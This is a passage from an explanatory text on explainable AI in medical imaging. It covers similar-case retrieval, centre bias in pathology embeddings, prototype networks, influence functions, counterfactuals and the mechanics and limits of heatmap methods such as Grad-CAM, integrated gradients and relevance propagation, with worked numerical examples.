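A fairer display would show the nearest cases of each diagnosis, with their distances. Here the nearest malignant lesion is at 1.0 and the nearest benign one at 1.2, which is close to a tie. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an image search tool called SMILY, designed with help from pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue. The pathologists asked for something like this display. They wanted to see the closest look-alikes from different diagnoses so that they wouldn't miss a possible diagnosis. One described this as a safety net: "what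 else could this look like?"

### Alike to the model

A model can predict malignancy even when two of the three nearest cases are benign, because the distance counts every number in the embedding equally, while the model's last layer gives each number its own weight. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the raw score is 4 times the first. A patient at (0.5, 0) has a score of 2, which is an 88% probability of malignancy. An archived case at (−0.5, 0) is 1.0 away, but its score is −2, or 12%. Another case, at (0.5, 3), is 3.0 away but has the same score as the patient.

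Showing the model's prediction for each archived case beside the confirmed diagnosis would therefore help. If the model also predicted malignancy for the two benign neighbours, it has already been wrong about lesions like this one, but if it classified both correctly, their presence is less worrying.

A case can resemble the new one in the model's representation without having caused the prediction. An archived case that was not in the training data cannot have affected the prediction. Lenoir and colleagues likewise warn that retrieving similar cases does not prove causal reasoning or show that a model is valid. The nearest cases do cause the prediction when a model decides by a vote among them, but a vote among the three nearest lesions in the table would have come out benign.

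SMILY's embeddings come from a general-purpose network that makes no diagnosis. The images it finds are therefore reference material, like pictures in a textbook, and don't explain any diagnosis by a model.

Software can show why two images count as similar. *CheXtriev* (2026) presents a search system for chest radiographs that covers one anatomical region of the retrieved image at a time and recomputes its cosine similarity to the new image. If covering the heart sharply lowers the similarity, the heart was important to the match. The resulting heatmap shows which regions mattered to the match, but it doesn't explain the diagnosis.

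### Similarity that doctors do not share

A pathologist may care about inflammation at one moment and the shape of the glands at the next. A fixed measure of distance between images cannot adjust to these changes, so the images it ranks highest may be clinically irrelevant.

Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026), in *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, measured how often a search finds a clinical match. They collected 86,144 pairs of images from published case reports. In each pair, two patients had the same type of abnormality in the same part of the body. Language models formed the pairs by reading the text alone, and two reviewers accepted about 90% of a sample of 163. The researchers then ran 8,096 searches with BiomedCLIP, a network trained on figures and captions from medical papers. Only 21.5% of the searches had a listed match in the top ten.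 Training the network on other pairs raised this to 28.3%, and a version that also received a short text naming the finding reached 43.0%.

These percentages are too low, because the list leaves out many images that a doctor would accept. A radiologist checked the top five results for 17 of the searches with text, and 12 of those searches had found at least one image with the right diagnosis. But a doctor can add the name of the finding only if they already have some idea what it is.

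Cai and colleagues addressed this by letting pathologists adjust the search. They could crop the part of the image that mattered, mark good results to get more like them, or move a slider for a feature such as fused glands. To build a slider, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of images with and without the feature, and took the direction *V* at right angles to the classifier's boundary. Setting the slider to 0.5 moves the search from the original embedding *q* to *q* + 0.5*V*, and the software finds the cases nearest to the new point.

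Twelve pathologists then assessed six difficult prostate images each, three with these tools and three with an ordinary search page. On a seven-point scale, they rated the usefulness of the images they found at 4.7 with the tools and 3.7 without, and the system's capability at 6.0 with the tools and 4.7 without. The tools had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, although Cai and colleagues note that detecting a subtle difference would require a full clinical trial. The increase in trust calls for caution because the sliders can also act like the filter in the lesion example. Fused glands help distinguish grade 4 prostate cancer from grade 3, so a pathologist who suspects grade 4 and asks for more fused glands will probably get more grade 4 images.

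### The same hospital instead of the same disease

Two tissue samples can also have similar embeddings because the same laboratory stained and scanned them. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models, large networks whose embeddings other software reuses for many tasks. They took 2,000 small images covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, found the 50 nearest neighbours of each, and computed a robustness index:

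*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

In this collection, a random neighbour would share the cancer type about 21% of the time and the centre equally often, so an index below 1 means that the centre influenced the choice of neighbours more than the cancer type did. Nine of the ten models scored below 1. The exception, Virchow2, scored 1.2, and the worst of the newer models, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74. When a vote among Phikon-v2's neighbours gave the wrong cancer type, the closest neighbours with the wrong type came from the patient's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A pathologist shown such neighbours would see several cases that agree, and could easily miss that they share a staining recipe.

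Attempts to correct this have had mixed results. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) found that the centre's signature carries through to predictions for whole slides, and that ComBat, a standard statistical correction, did not help consistently. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study by Kömen and colleagues in which none of 20 models was fully robust. Correcting both the stain colours and the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

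Retraining the network looks more promising. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten models further training at the company Waiv. The models' average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on an index related to de Jong and colleagues' but with a different scale, though one older model, Phikon, reached only 0.63. Before the additional training, Phikon-v2's embeddings clustered by medical centre, regardless of whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards they clustered by whether cancer was present, even though the training had used no images from those centres. A hospital can check its own system by repeating a search while excluding its own cases. If the diagnoses of the nearest cases change a lot, the first set may have matched because they came from the same laboratory.

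### Patients missing from the archive

A search for similar cases always returns something, because some case is always the nearest. Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009), in *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, built an early archive of 24,804 skin images from 3,415 patients, all of whom they describe as Caucasian. For a patient with dark skin, such a system would still show the nearest lesions, and the user could not tell from the images that the archive had no comparable patients.

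*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises radiologists to check that the reference cases represent the relevant patients. The software could help by stating how many archived patients resemble the current patient in age, sex and skin type, and by reporting "no close match" when the nearest case is too different. Archives can also be unrepresentative because of how their cases were selected. Shmueli and colleagues collected images from case reports, which doctors often publish because a case is rare or unusual. Such images are useful for recognising an odd presentation, but they are a poor guide to how common a diagnosis is.

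### Predicting from prototypes

In a prototype network, the comparison with examples is part of the prediction. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It divides an image into a coarse grid and computes an embedding for each cell. Each prototype is an embedding of the same length. For every prototype, the network finds the closest cell and converts the distance *d* into a similarity

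*s* = log[ (*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*) ]

where *ε* is a tiny constant. The similarity is high when the distance is small and approaches zero when it is large. The raw score for a diagnosis is then a weighted sum of the similarities, *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + and so on. During training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest real patch from a training image, so that people can look at it.

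Suppose the edge of a new lesion has a similarity of 2.5 to a melanoma prototype with a weight of 1.2, which adds 3.0 to the score for malignancy. A dark area resembles another melanoma prototype and adds 0.5. A regular patch has a similarity of 1.5 to a benign mole with a weight of −1.0, which subtracts 1.5. The total score is 2.0, which corresponds to an 88% probability of malignancy.

These prototypes did produce the score, which can't be said of a retrieved case. But we still can't tell why the model treats two patches as similar, because the embeddings come from the same kind of unreadable network as before. The match might depend on colour, texture or a flaw in the image. Each cell's embedding also depends on parts of the image around it, so the displayed patch may leave out something that affected the match.

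This training does not ensure that a prototype has clinical meaning. It could be a patch of a ruler or the corner of an image. Before anyone uses the model, developers can ask clinicians to inspect all the prototypes, which is practical because there may be only a few dozen. The developers can then remove the meaningless ones and refit the weights. To find out what a match depends on, they can change the colour or contrast of the matched region and recompute the similarity.

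### Ten clinicians and a prototype network

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson and colleagues tested whether prototypes help clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician took part. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging age by eye was new to them. At each stage, the participants assessed 65 images from pregnancies of 13 to 42 weeks.

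In stage 1, participants saw only the image. At least a day later, in stage 2, they also saw the model's estimate. After at least another day, in stage 3, they saw the estimate together with heatmaps and boxes that matched parts of the image with parts of training images from fetuses of known age. The instructions described this as "this looks like that".

The model was a version of ProtoPNet that chose among 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. It had 65 prototypes, too many to show, so the researchers removed the small weights. The four prototypes shown on the screen then accounted for 80% of the model's calculation on average, up from 42%, but the remaining 20% was still not shown.

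| Stage | Mean error | Estimates within the model's range | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image only | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| 2. With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| 3. With estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The model's own mean error was 9.4 days. The clinicians clearly did better when they saw its estimate, but the further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.6). With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. Every participant went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

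Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, error fell by 0.2 to 7.1 days for six participants and rose by 0.4 to 4.6 days for four. One participant said that seeing which area the model used improved their trust. Their agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another lost interest in the model because of the explanations and chose not to reveal its predictions. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

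The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so anything that persuaded them to copy it was likely to reduce their errors. The gains do not show that anyone learned from the prototypes. Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether participants relied on the model appropriately. They counted a decision as appropriate if the participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was worse. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not a significant change either.

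Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved (*r* = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). But they gave these ratings after stage 3, and age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have known in advance which staff should see the explanations. Trust in the model did not change significantly between stages 2 and 3. Over the whole study, participants' comfort with using such software in their work fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

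Some complaints were about images that the model treats as similar but clinicians do not. One participant saw boxes that were sometimes on the back of the skull and sometimes on the frontal bone, when the test image was not in the same position. Another could not understand why some explanations involved fetuses of a completely different age. The age differences may arise partly because the researchers let each prototype count towards several age ranges. Other experiments have compared example images with marked regions on chest radiographs, and have shown lay people similar skin images.

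### Which training cases shaped the prediction?

A developer could find out whether a training case affected a prediction by removing the case, retraining the model and comparing the results. Doing this for each of 100,000 images would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, an older statistical tool that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the change in the prediction without retraining.

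Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss *L*, a measure of error, over *n* cases. If *f*(*x*) is the model's output for patient *x*, removing training case *z* changes it by approximately

(1/*n*) × ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) measures how the loss on case *z* changes with each weight, and so how strongly the case pulled on the weights during training. The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying ∇*L*(*z*) by the inverse of *H* gives how far the weights would move if the case were removed from training. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) converts that movement into a change in the model's output for this patient.

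A very crude model can be trained on the five archived lesions to ignore appearance and give everyone the same risk, 60%, which is the share of malignant cases. The loss is half the squared difference between the predicted risk and the true label (1 for malignant, 0 for benign). For a malignant case the gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and the curvature is 1, so the formula gives −0.4/5 = −0.08, a fall of 8 percentage points. Actually removing the case leaves two malignant lesions out of four, or 50%, a fall of 10 points. The estimate is slightly off because the formula treats the removal as a very small change, an approximation that is more accurate when there are many cases.

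All three malignant lesions have the same influence in this model, although one is at a distance of 1.0 from the patient and another at 2.4. In realistic models, similar cases often have more influence, but a mislabelled case that looks nothing like the patient can too. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* suggests prototype retrieval for finding which earlier cases most influenced a prediction, but a case's nearness to the patient doesn't measure its influence.

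For large networks, the estimates can be unstable. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so software must approximate it. Some of the curvatures are close to zero, and dividing by them would magnify small errors, so developers add a constant to each. Where the curvature is 0.01, raising the constant from 0.001 to 0.01 nearly halves that curvature's contribution to the result. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is often untrue of large networks. Retraining from a different random start may also produce a different list of influential cases.

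Developers can compute influences for several trained copies of the model and keep only the cases that rank high in all of them. They can also remove the top 100 cases, retrain the model, and check that the prediction changes more than when they remove 100 random cases. The ranking is mainly useful for repairing a model, since a wrongly labelled image that ranks high is worth correcting. A clinician would learn less from an influential case that doesn't resemble the patient.

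### Changing the patient's own case

To find a counterfactual *x*′ for the patient's case *x*, software searches for the version that minimises

*d*(*x*, *x*′) + *λ* × [ *f*(*x*′) − *t* ]²

The first term penalises large changes to the case, and the second penalises an output far from the target *t*. With a small *λ*, the search stays close to the original case and may not change the prediction, so the software can raise *λ* until the prediction changes.

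Suppose a model scores a lesion from its border irregularity *a* and colour variation *b*, both on standard scales, with a raw score of 2*a* + *b* − 3. A lesion with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 has a raw score of 2, which is a probability of 88%. The target is a raw score of 0, or 50%. If *d* is the sum of the squared changes, the closest solution is *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.6, a lesion with a somewhat smoother border and more even colour. If *d* is the sum of the absolute changes, the closest solution reduces *a* to 1 and leaves *b* unchanged. Both solutions describe the model correctly, but a doctor who sees only the second might wrongly conclude that colour plays no part.

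Images are harder because a search over individual pixels tends to find faint speckle that changes the output without changing anything a person can see. Developers therefore often use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, and search only among the images it can make. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives the example of a high-risk mammogram whose counterfactual has a smaller or smoother lesion. If the lesion becomes both smaller and smoother, the picture does not show which change mattered, and the developer has to make each one separately and run the model again. (Similar editing can test for a shortcut, for instance by erasing a chest drain.)

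Nicolson and colleagues note that there are few guarantees that images from generative models will be plausible or clinically meaningful. A generator trained on few images of dark-skinned patients might lighten the skin while shrinking a lesion. Radiologists or dermatologists can check for such problems by trying to tell generated images from real ones, and developers can restrict the changes to one region of the image. Developers can also show a real case with the opposite prediction. In the archive example, this could be the benign lesion at 1.2 if the model classifies it correctly. Its image will be realistic, but the lesion will differ from the patient's in many ways unrelated to the prediction.

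### Other people's records

Real examples also raise a privacy problem, because they show one patient's data to another patient's doctor. Removing the name may not be enough to hide the patient's identity if the image shows a tattoo or a very rare tumour. A prototype network stores patches of its training images, so every hospital that installs the network also receives those patches. Showing a training case also reveals that the model was trained on that patient's data.

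To protect patients' privacy, hospitals can limit searches to their own archives and to staff who may already see those records, or use only images that patients have agreed to publish. Published images still need checking. Shmueli and colleagues withheld 68 of their 86,893 images, nearly all because of licensing, but one because it was awaiting a privacy review. Generated images don't show real patients unless the generator reproduces an image it has memorised. But a generated lesion has no biopsy result, and clinicians look at old cases largely because the diagnosis is known.

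## How is a heatmap made?

A heatmap shows only the patient's own image, coloured for one output of the model. A model that checks a radiograph for 14 findings can have 14 heatmaps for the same radiograph, so a reader has to know which finding each heatmap is for. Some methods calculate the colours from the network's gradients and internal layers, while others change parts of the image and run the model again.

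### Gradients for single pixels

One of the earliest methods for deep networks uses the gradient of the raw score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For images very close to the original image *I*, the network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels,

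*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*

and the weight *w* of each pixel is its gradient. A pixel in a colour photograph has three gradients, for red, green and blue. The map takes the largest and ignores its sign:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = max over *c* of |*w*(*i*, *j*, *c*)|

The software finds all the gradients in a single pass backwards through the network, so the map is quick to make. Where the map is bright, a small change to that pixel in the image would alter the score a lot. Because the formula drops the gradient's sign, the map doesn't show whether making the pixel brighter would raise or lower the score.

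Gradients can also miss something important. Suppose the score for a finding rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness of a spot goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1 however bright the spot becomes. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the spot dark, although the score would be 0 without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to argue for integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline image *x*′, often plain black, and turns it gradually into the patient's image *x*. For each pixel *i*, the software averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

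*IG*(*i*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

For the spot, the gradient is 1 during the first half of the change and 0 during the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives 1, which is the full score.

Integrated gradients are complete, like SHAP values, so the pixel values add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference in output between the two images. The software approximates the integral in 20 to 300 small steps. Developers can compare the sum of the pixel values with the difference in output and add steps if the two are too far apart.

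The choice of baseline affects the map. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black always gets zero, because *xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ* is zero. Air looks dark on a chest radiograph, so the dark space beside a collapsed lung would get little credit even if the model relied on it. A developer could use a blurred copy of the image or an average image instead, but the map would then show each pixel's influence relative to that baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such choices that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they want researchers to report the baseline with the map.

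### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Most heatmaps in radiology use a late layer of the network instead of single pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter's responses form a grid called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern is present. Later layers have coarser grids, but their filters respond to more complicated patterns, such as parts of objects.

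Some networks end by averaging each feature map into one number and adding up the averages with a weight for each. For these networks, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map. If *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the value of feature map *k* in one cell of the grid, and *wₖ* is the weight of that feature map for the class, then

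*M*(*i*, *j*) = Σ over *k* of *wₖAₖ*(*i*, *j*)

In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

Many networks have a different ending, and Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers and retrain them. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, avoids this by calculating the weights from gradients. With *y* for the raw score and *Z* for the number of cells, the weight of each feature map and the final map *L* are

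*αₖ* = (1/*Z*) × Σ over *i*, *j* of ∂*y* / ∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*)

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max[ 0, Σ over *k* of *αₖAₖ*(*i*, *j*) ]

The second formula sets negative values to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to see only the regions that support the class. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. Later methods such as Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM weight or combine the feature maps differently, as Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) explain in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the model's score for the masked image to set that map's weight, so it needs no gradients.

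### A bright spot for an unlikely finding

A very small network shows what the clipping hides. It has two feature maps, each with four cells.

| Cell | First feature map | Second feature map | Grad-CAM before clipping | Grad-CAM after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **−1** | **2** |

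The feature maps have averages of 1 and 0.75 and weights of 2 and −4. The raw score is therefore 2 × 1 − 4 × 0.75 = −1, which corresponds to a probability of about 27%. Raising any one cell by 1 raises the average of its map by 0.25, so the gradient is 0.5 in every cell of the first map and −1 in every cell of the second. Multiplying each map by its gradient, which is its Grad-CAM weight, gives 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right.

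Clipping removes the −3. The display then usually rescales the colours so that the highest remaining value gets the brightest colour. The radiologist sees a single bright spot, although the model scored the finding as unlikely because the evidence against it was stronger than the evidence for it. If the second feature map had been empty, the score would have been 2 and the probability 88%, but the heatmap would have looked the same.

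Real networks produce such heatmaps too. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until a network was more than 99.99% sure that it showed an airliner. The network then gave both animals probabilities below one in a quadrillion, but the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as a strength, because the method withstood the tampering. For clinicians, it is a reason not to treat a clear heatmap as a sign that the model found the disease.

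The missing evidence is easy to display. Selvaraju and colleagues also find regions that count against a class by reversing the signs of the gradients. In the small network, this changes the weights to −0.5 and 1 and leaves a single bright spot at the bottom right. A radiologist who saw both spots and the probability of 27% would understand much better why the score was low.

### Why the map is not a second opinion

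Before clipping, the map in the example sums to −1, which is also the score. This happens in every network that ends with averages and a weighted sum. The network averages over the cells first and then adds up the feature maps, while Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps in each cell first. The order makes no difference to the total:

Σ over *k* of *wₖ* × [ (1/*Z*) Σ over *i*, *j* of *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*) ] = Σ over *i*, *j* of [ (1/*Z*) Σ over *k* of *wₖAₖ*(*i*, *j*) ]

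If the network also adds a constant *b* to its score, the map sums to the score minus *b*.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, confirmed that the two methods match on DenseNet-121, a widely used network. For eight radiographs, they compared the class activation map with Grad-CAM multiplied by the number of cells. The largest difference was about 0.00002, on maps that peaked at 31.25. They describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence in the score, not an independent measurement. The map and the score come from the same feature maps and weights, so a bright patch is not separate confirmation of a score of "90%", though a radiologist who reads the score and then sees the patch may feel that it is.

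The map adds location to the score. Moving the 4 in the example to another corner would move the bright spot without changing the score. The spot is informative if a radiologist knows that the disease cannot occur in that corner. In networks with more layers after the feature maps, the map's total may not match the score, but Grad-CAM still uses the same internal calculation.

### Passing the score back through the layers

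Relevance propagation starts with the score and divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same in every layer. Their basic rule gives each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed. If *aᵢ* is the output of unit *i* and *wᵢⱼ* its weight for unit *j* in the next layer, its relevance is

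*Rᵢ* = Σ over *j* of [ *aᵢwᵢⱼ* / Σ over *h* of *aₕwₕⱼ* ] × *Rⱼ*

In the small network, the two averages contribute 2 and −3 to a score of −1. The first therefore gets −1 × 2/(−1) = 2, and the second gets −3. The unclipped Grad-CAM map has the same numbers. In a real network the software would continue down to single pixels, so the map would be much finer.

Bach and colleagues show that a rule can keep the total constant and still divide it in a misleading way. If the shares depended only on the size of each contribution and not its sign, the two averages would get −0.4 and −0.6. The total would still be −1, but the first feature map would appear to count against a finding that it supports.

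The basic rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 has inputs that contributed 3 and −2.9. Dividing each contribution by their sum, 0.1, and multiplying by the relevance gives shares of 60 and −58. Developers can add a constant to the denominator to prevent this. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a constant of 1 for the last layer of its tissue-image networks. In this example, that would reduce the shares to about 5.5 and −5.3, but they would add up to only 0.2, so most of the relevance would be lost. The finished maps keep the negative values, showing evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue.

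### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no access to the network's layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian dog, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible. The region that produces the strongest response inside the network isn't always the one that most affects its answer. In a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response reacted to lettering, but covering a wheel affected the answer most.

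The method is slow, since moving a 32-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 625 runs of the model. The result also depends on the size and colour of the square. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop simply because the network was not trained on images like the altered one.

If covering a corner in the small network sets its cell to zero, covering the top left lowers the score by 2 and covering the bottom right raises it by 3. Occlusion agrees with Grad-CAM and relevance propagation here because the score is a plain sum over the cells. Most networks also respond to combinations of regions. For example, a model might measure fluid on each side of the chest and use only the higher of the two results. If both sides have the same amount of fluid, covering either one leaves the score unchanged, so the occlusion map is blank even though the fluid determines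 the score.

Even complete methods can divide a joint effect differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give half to each. Such differences are common in practice. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

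LIME and SHAP can treat patches of an image as features. For LIME, Chapagai and colleagues divided each radiograph into superpixels (irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and blacked out different patches in 1,000 copies. Each patch then gets a single colour based on its weight in the fitted sum, so a small nodule that shares a patch with healthy lung gets the same colour as the lung.

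SHAP can score the same patches by revealing them in different orders, but Chapagai and colleagues used expected gradients, a faster version that scores single pixels. It resembles integrated gradients but replaces the black baseline with real images, here 50 randomly chosen radiographs. As with laboratory values, a different reference group could change the scores.

### Why vision transformers are harder

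A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers, and repeatedly mixes information between patches using attention weights. Chapagai and colleagues trained one that used 400 patches. It calculated its scores from an additional list of numbers, the class token, which collects information from all the patches.

Grad-CAM fits this design badly. The final versions of the patches do not feed into the score, so their gradients are zero and the software has to use an earlier point in the network. There, the attention weights make some patches count more than others, so the gradients differ from patch to patch. Grad-CAM combines them into one weight for the whole image and loses those differences. In a convolutional network that ends with averages, the gradient is the same in every cell, so combining the gradients loses nothing. By the late layers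 of a transformer, each patch also contains information from many others, so a patch may be bright because of something elsewhere in the image.

Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of each map that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A value of 1 means that the map is no more concentrated on the chest than an evenly coloured image. For findings that the models flagged, the median values at the three sites were between 1.55 and 1.67 for the convolutional network, but only between 0.98 and 1.21 for the transformer. For the transformer, the values from LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other (correlations of 0.51 to 0.62) but poorly with those from Grad-CAM (0.08 to 0.22), so its more even maps are more likely due to Grad-CAM than to the transformer using the whole image. Chapagai and colleagues did not test the methods that other researchers have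 designed specifically for transformers.

### Resolution

The last feature maps of many convolutional networks are only 7 cells wide for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 pixels. If the radiograph shows an area 35 cm wide, each cell covers 5 cm, which is larger than any lung nodule (by definition at most 3 cm). The network in Chapagai and colleagues' study had a 10 by 10 grid for images 320 pixels wide, so its cells also covered 32 pixels. Each cell responds to an area larger than itself, which makes the location even less certain.

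A finer grid has drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from a network called GoogLeNet, changing its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, and then retrained it. With five guesses allowed, its error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but its error in naming them rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. Developers can get a finer grid without retraining by applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that this made the maps less specific to the class.

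Another option is Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a detailed pixel map. The sharp edges can make the result look more precise than it is. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the pixel map looks almost the same for "cat" as for "dog", so only the coarse map is specific to one class. On a radiograph, crisp outlines of ribs and vessels inside a bright patch might provide very little information about the finding.

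### Smoothing, colour and threshold

Display software fills in the pixels between the centres of a heatmap's cells with intermediate values that the model did not calculate. As a result, few heatmaps look like a grid on a screen, and a bright square becomes a soft, rounded patch that can look like a lesion.

Many displays then hide everything below a threshold, and the width of the patch depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Suppose one cell in the 7 by 7 grid has a value of 1 and the others are zero. The smoothed patch has these widths across its centre:

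| Colour shown above | Width in pixels | Width on a 35 cm image |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the maximum | 54 | 8.5 cm |
| 50% of the maximum | 32 | 5 cm |
| 80% of the maximum | 13 | 2 cm |

Depending on the threshold, a radiologist could see a patch that covers much of a lung or one the size of a nodule from the same output. There is no standard threshold. To draw boxes around objects, Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum value and Zhou and colleagues used 20%.

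Rescaling the colours for each image makes a map with a peak of 0.02 look as bright as one with a peak of 20, so readers cannot compare two patients by colour. One strong region can also hide a weaker one. If a metal marker scores 10 and a tumour scores 3, the tumour disappears at a threshold of 50%. For their illustrations, Chapagai and colleagues set the top of the scale at the 99.5th percentile, which stops a few extreme pixels from dimming the rest. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, about 500 pixels then share the brightest colour, so the reader cannot tell which is the peak. A fixed scale for all patients, printed beside the image, would make the colours comparable, though weak maps would look faint.

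Colours also vary in meaning. In the first figure of the Grad-CAM paper, strong evidence is red in the Grad-CAM panels but blue in the occlusion panels, where blue stands for a drop in the score.

Smoothing can remove a real pattern. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Pixels around the edges of lesions had positive values, and those inside had negative ones. Averaging neighbouring pixels could cancel out these values, and ignoring their signs would turn each lesion into a solid patch.

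### Where, but not what

A heatmap can show where the evidence for a finding is without showing what the model responded to there, as with the red patch over the heart described earlier. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for photographs. Their map clearly located a cat but was too coarse to show why the network classified it as a tiger cat.

A finer heatmap narrows down what the network could have responded to, but does not identify it. The retina maps suggest that the edges of the lesions mattered, but the network could have responded to the edges' colour, sharpness or contrast with the background. As with counterfactuals, a developer would have to change each of these separately to find out which mattered.

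A bright patch also doesn't show in which direction the region would have to change to raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe positive regions as pixels whose intensity should increase to raise it. This is true of values in a feature map, but not necessarily of brightness in the image, because a filter may respond to darkness. A radiologist therefore can't tell from a Grad-CAM patch whether a denser, larger or sharper shadow would have raised the score further.

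Sundararajan and colleagues add that their method does not address how inputs interact or what logic the network follows. For example, if a model flagged a lung because it was darker than the other one, the heatmap could colour both lungs without showing that the model had compared them.

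## Does a heatmap show what the model relied on?

Even the location that a heatmap shows may be wrong, and a radiologist can't tell by checking whether the colour lies on the tumour. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) rejects human judgement as a test of faithfulness, as do Jacovi and Goldberg. Researchers therefore test heatmaps indirectly, for example by scrambling the model, building a network that cannot see part of the image, or hiding the coloured regions and running the model again.

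### Scrambling the model

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys what it has learned, so a heatmap that reflects that learning should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, a network that names objects in photographs, and randomised its layers in 17 steps, from the output back towards the image. After each step, they made new heatmaps for the same photographs and compared them with the original heatmaps.

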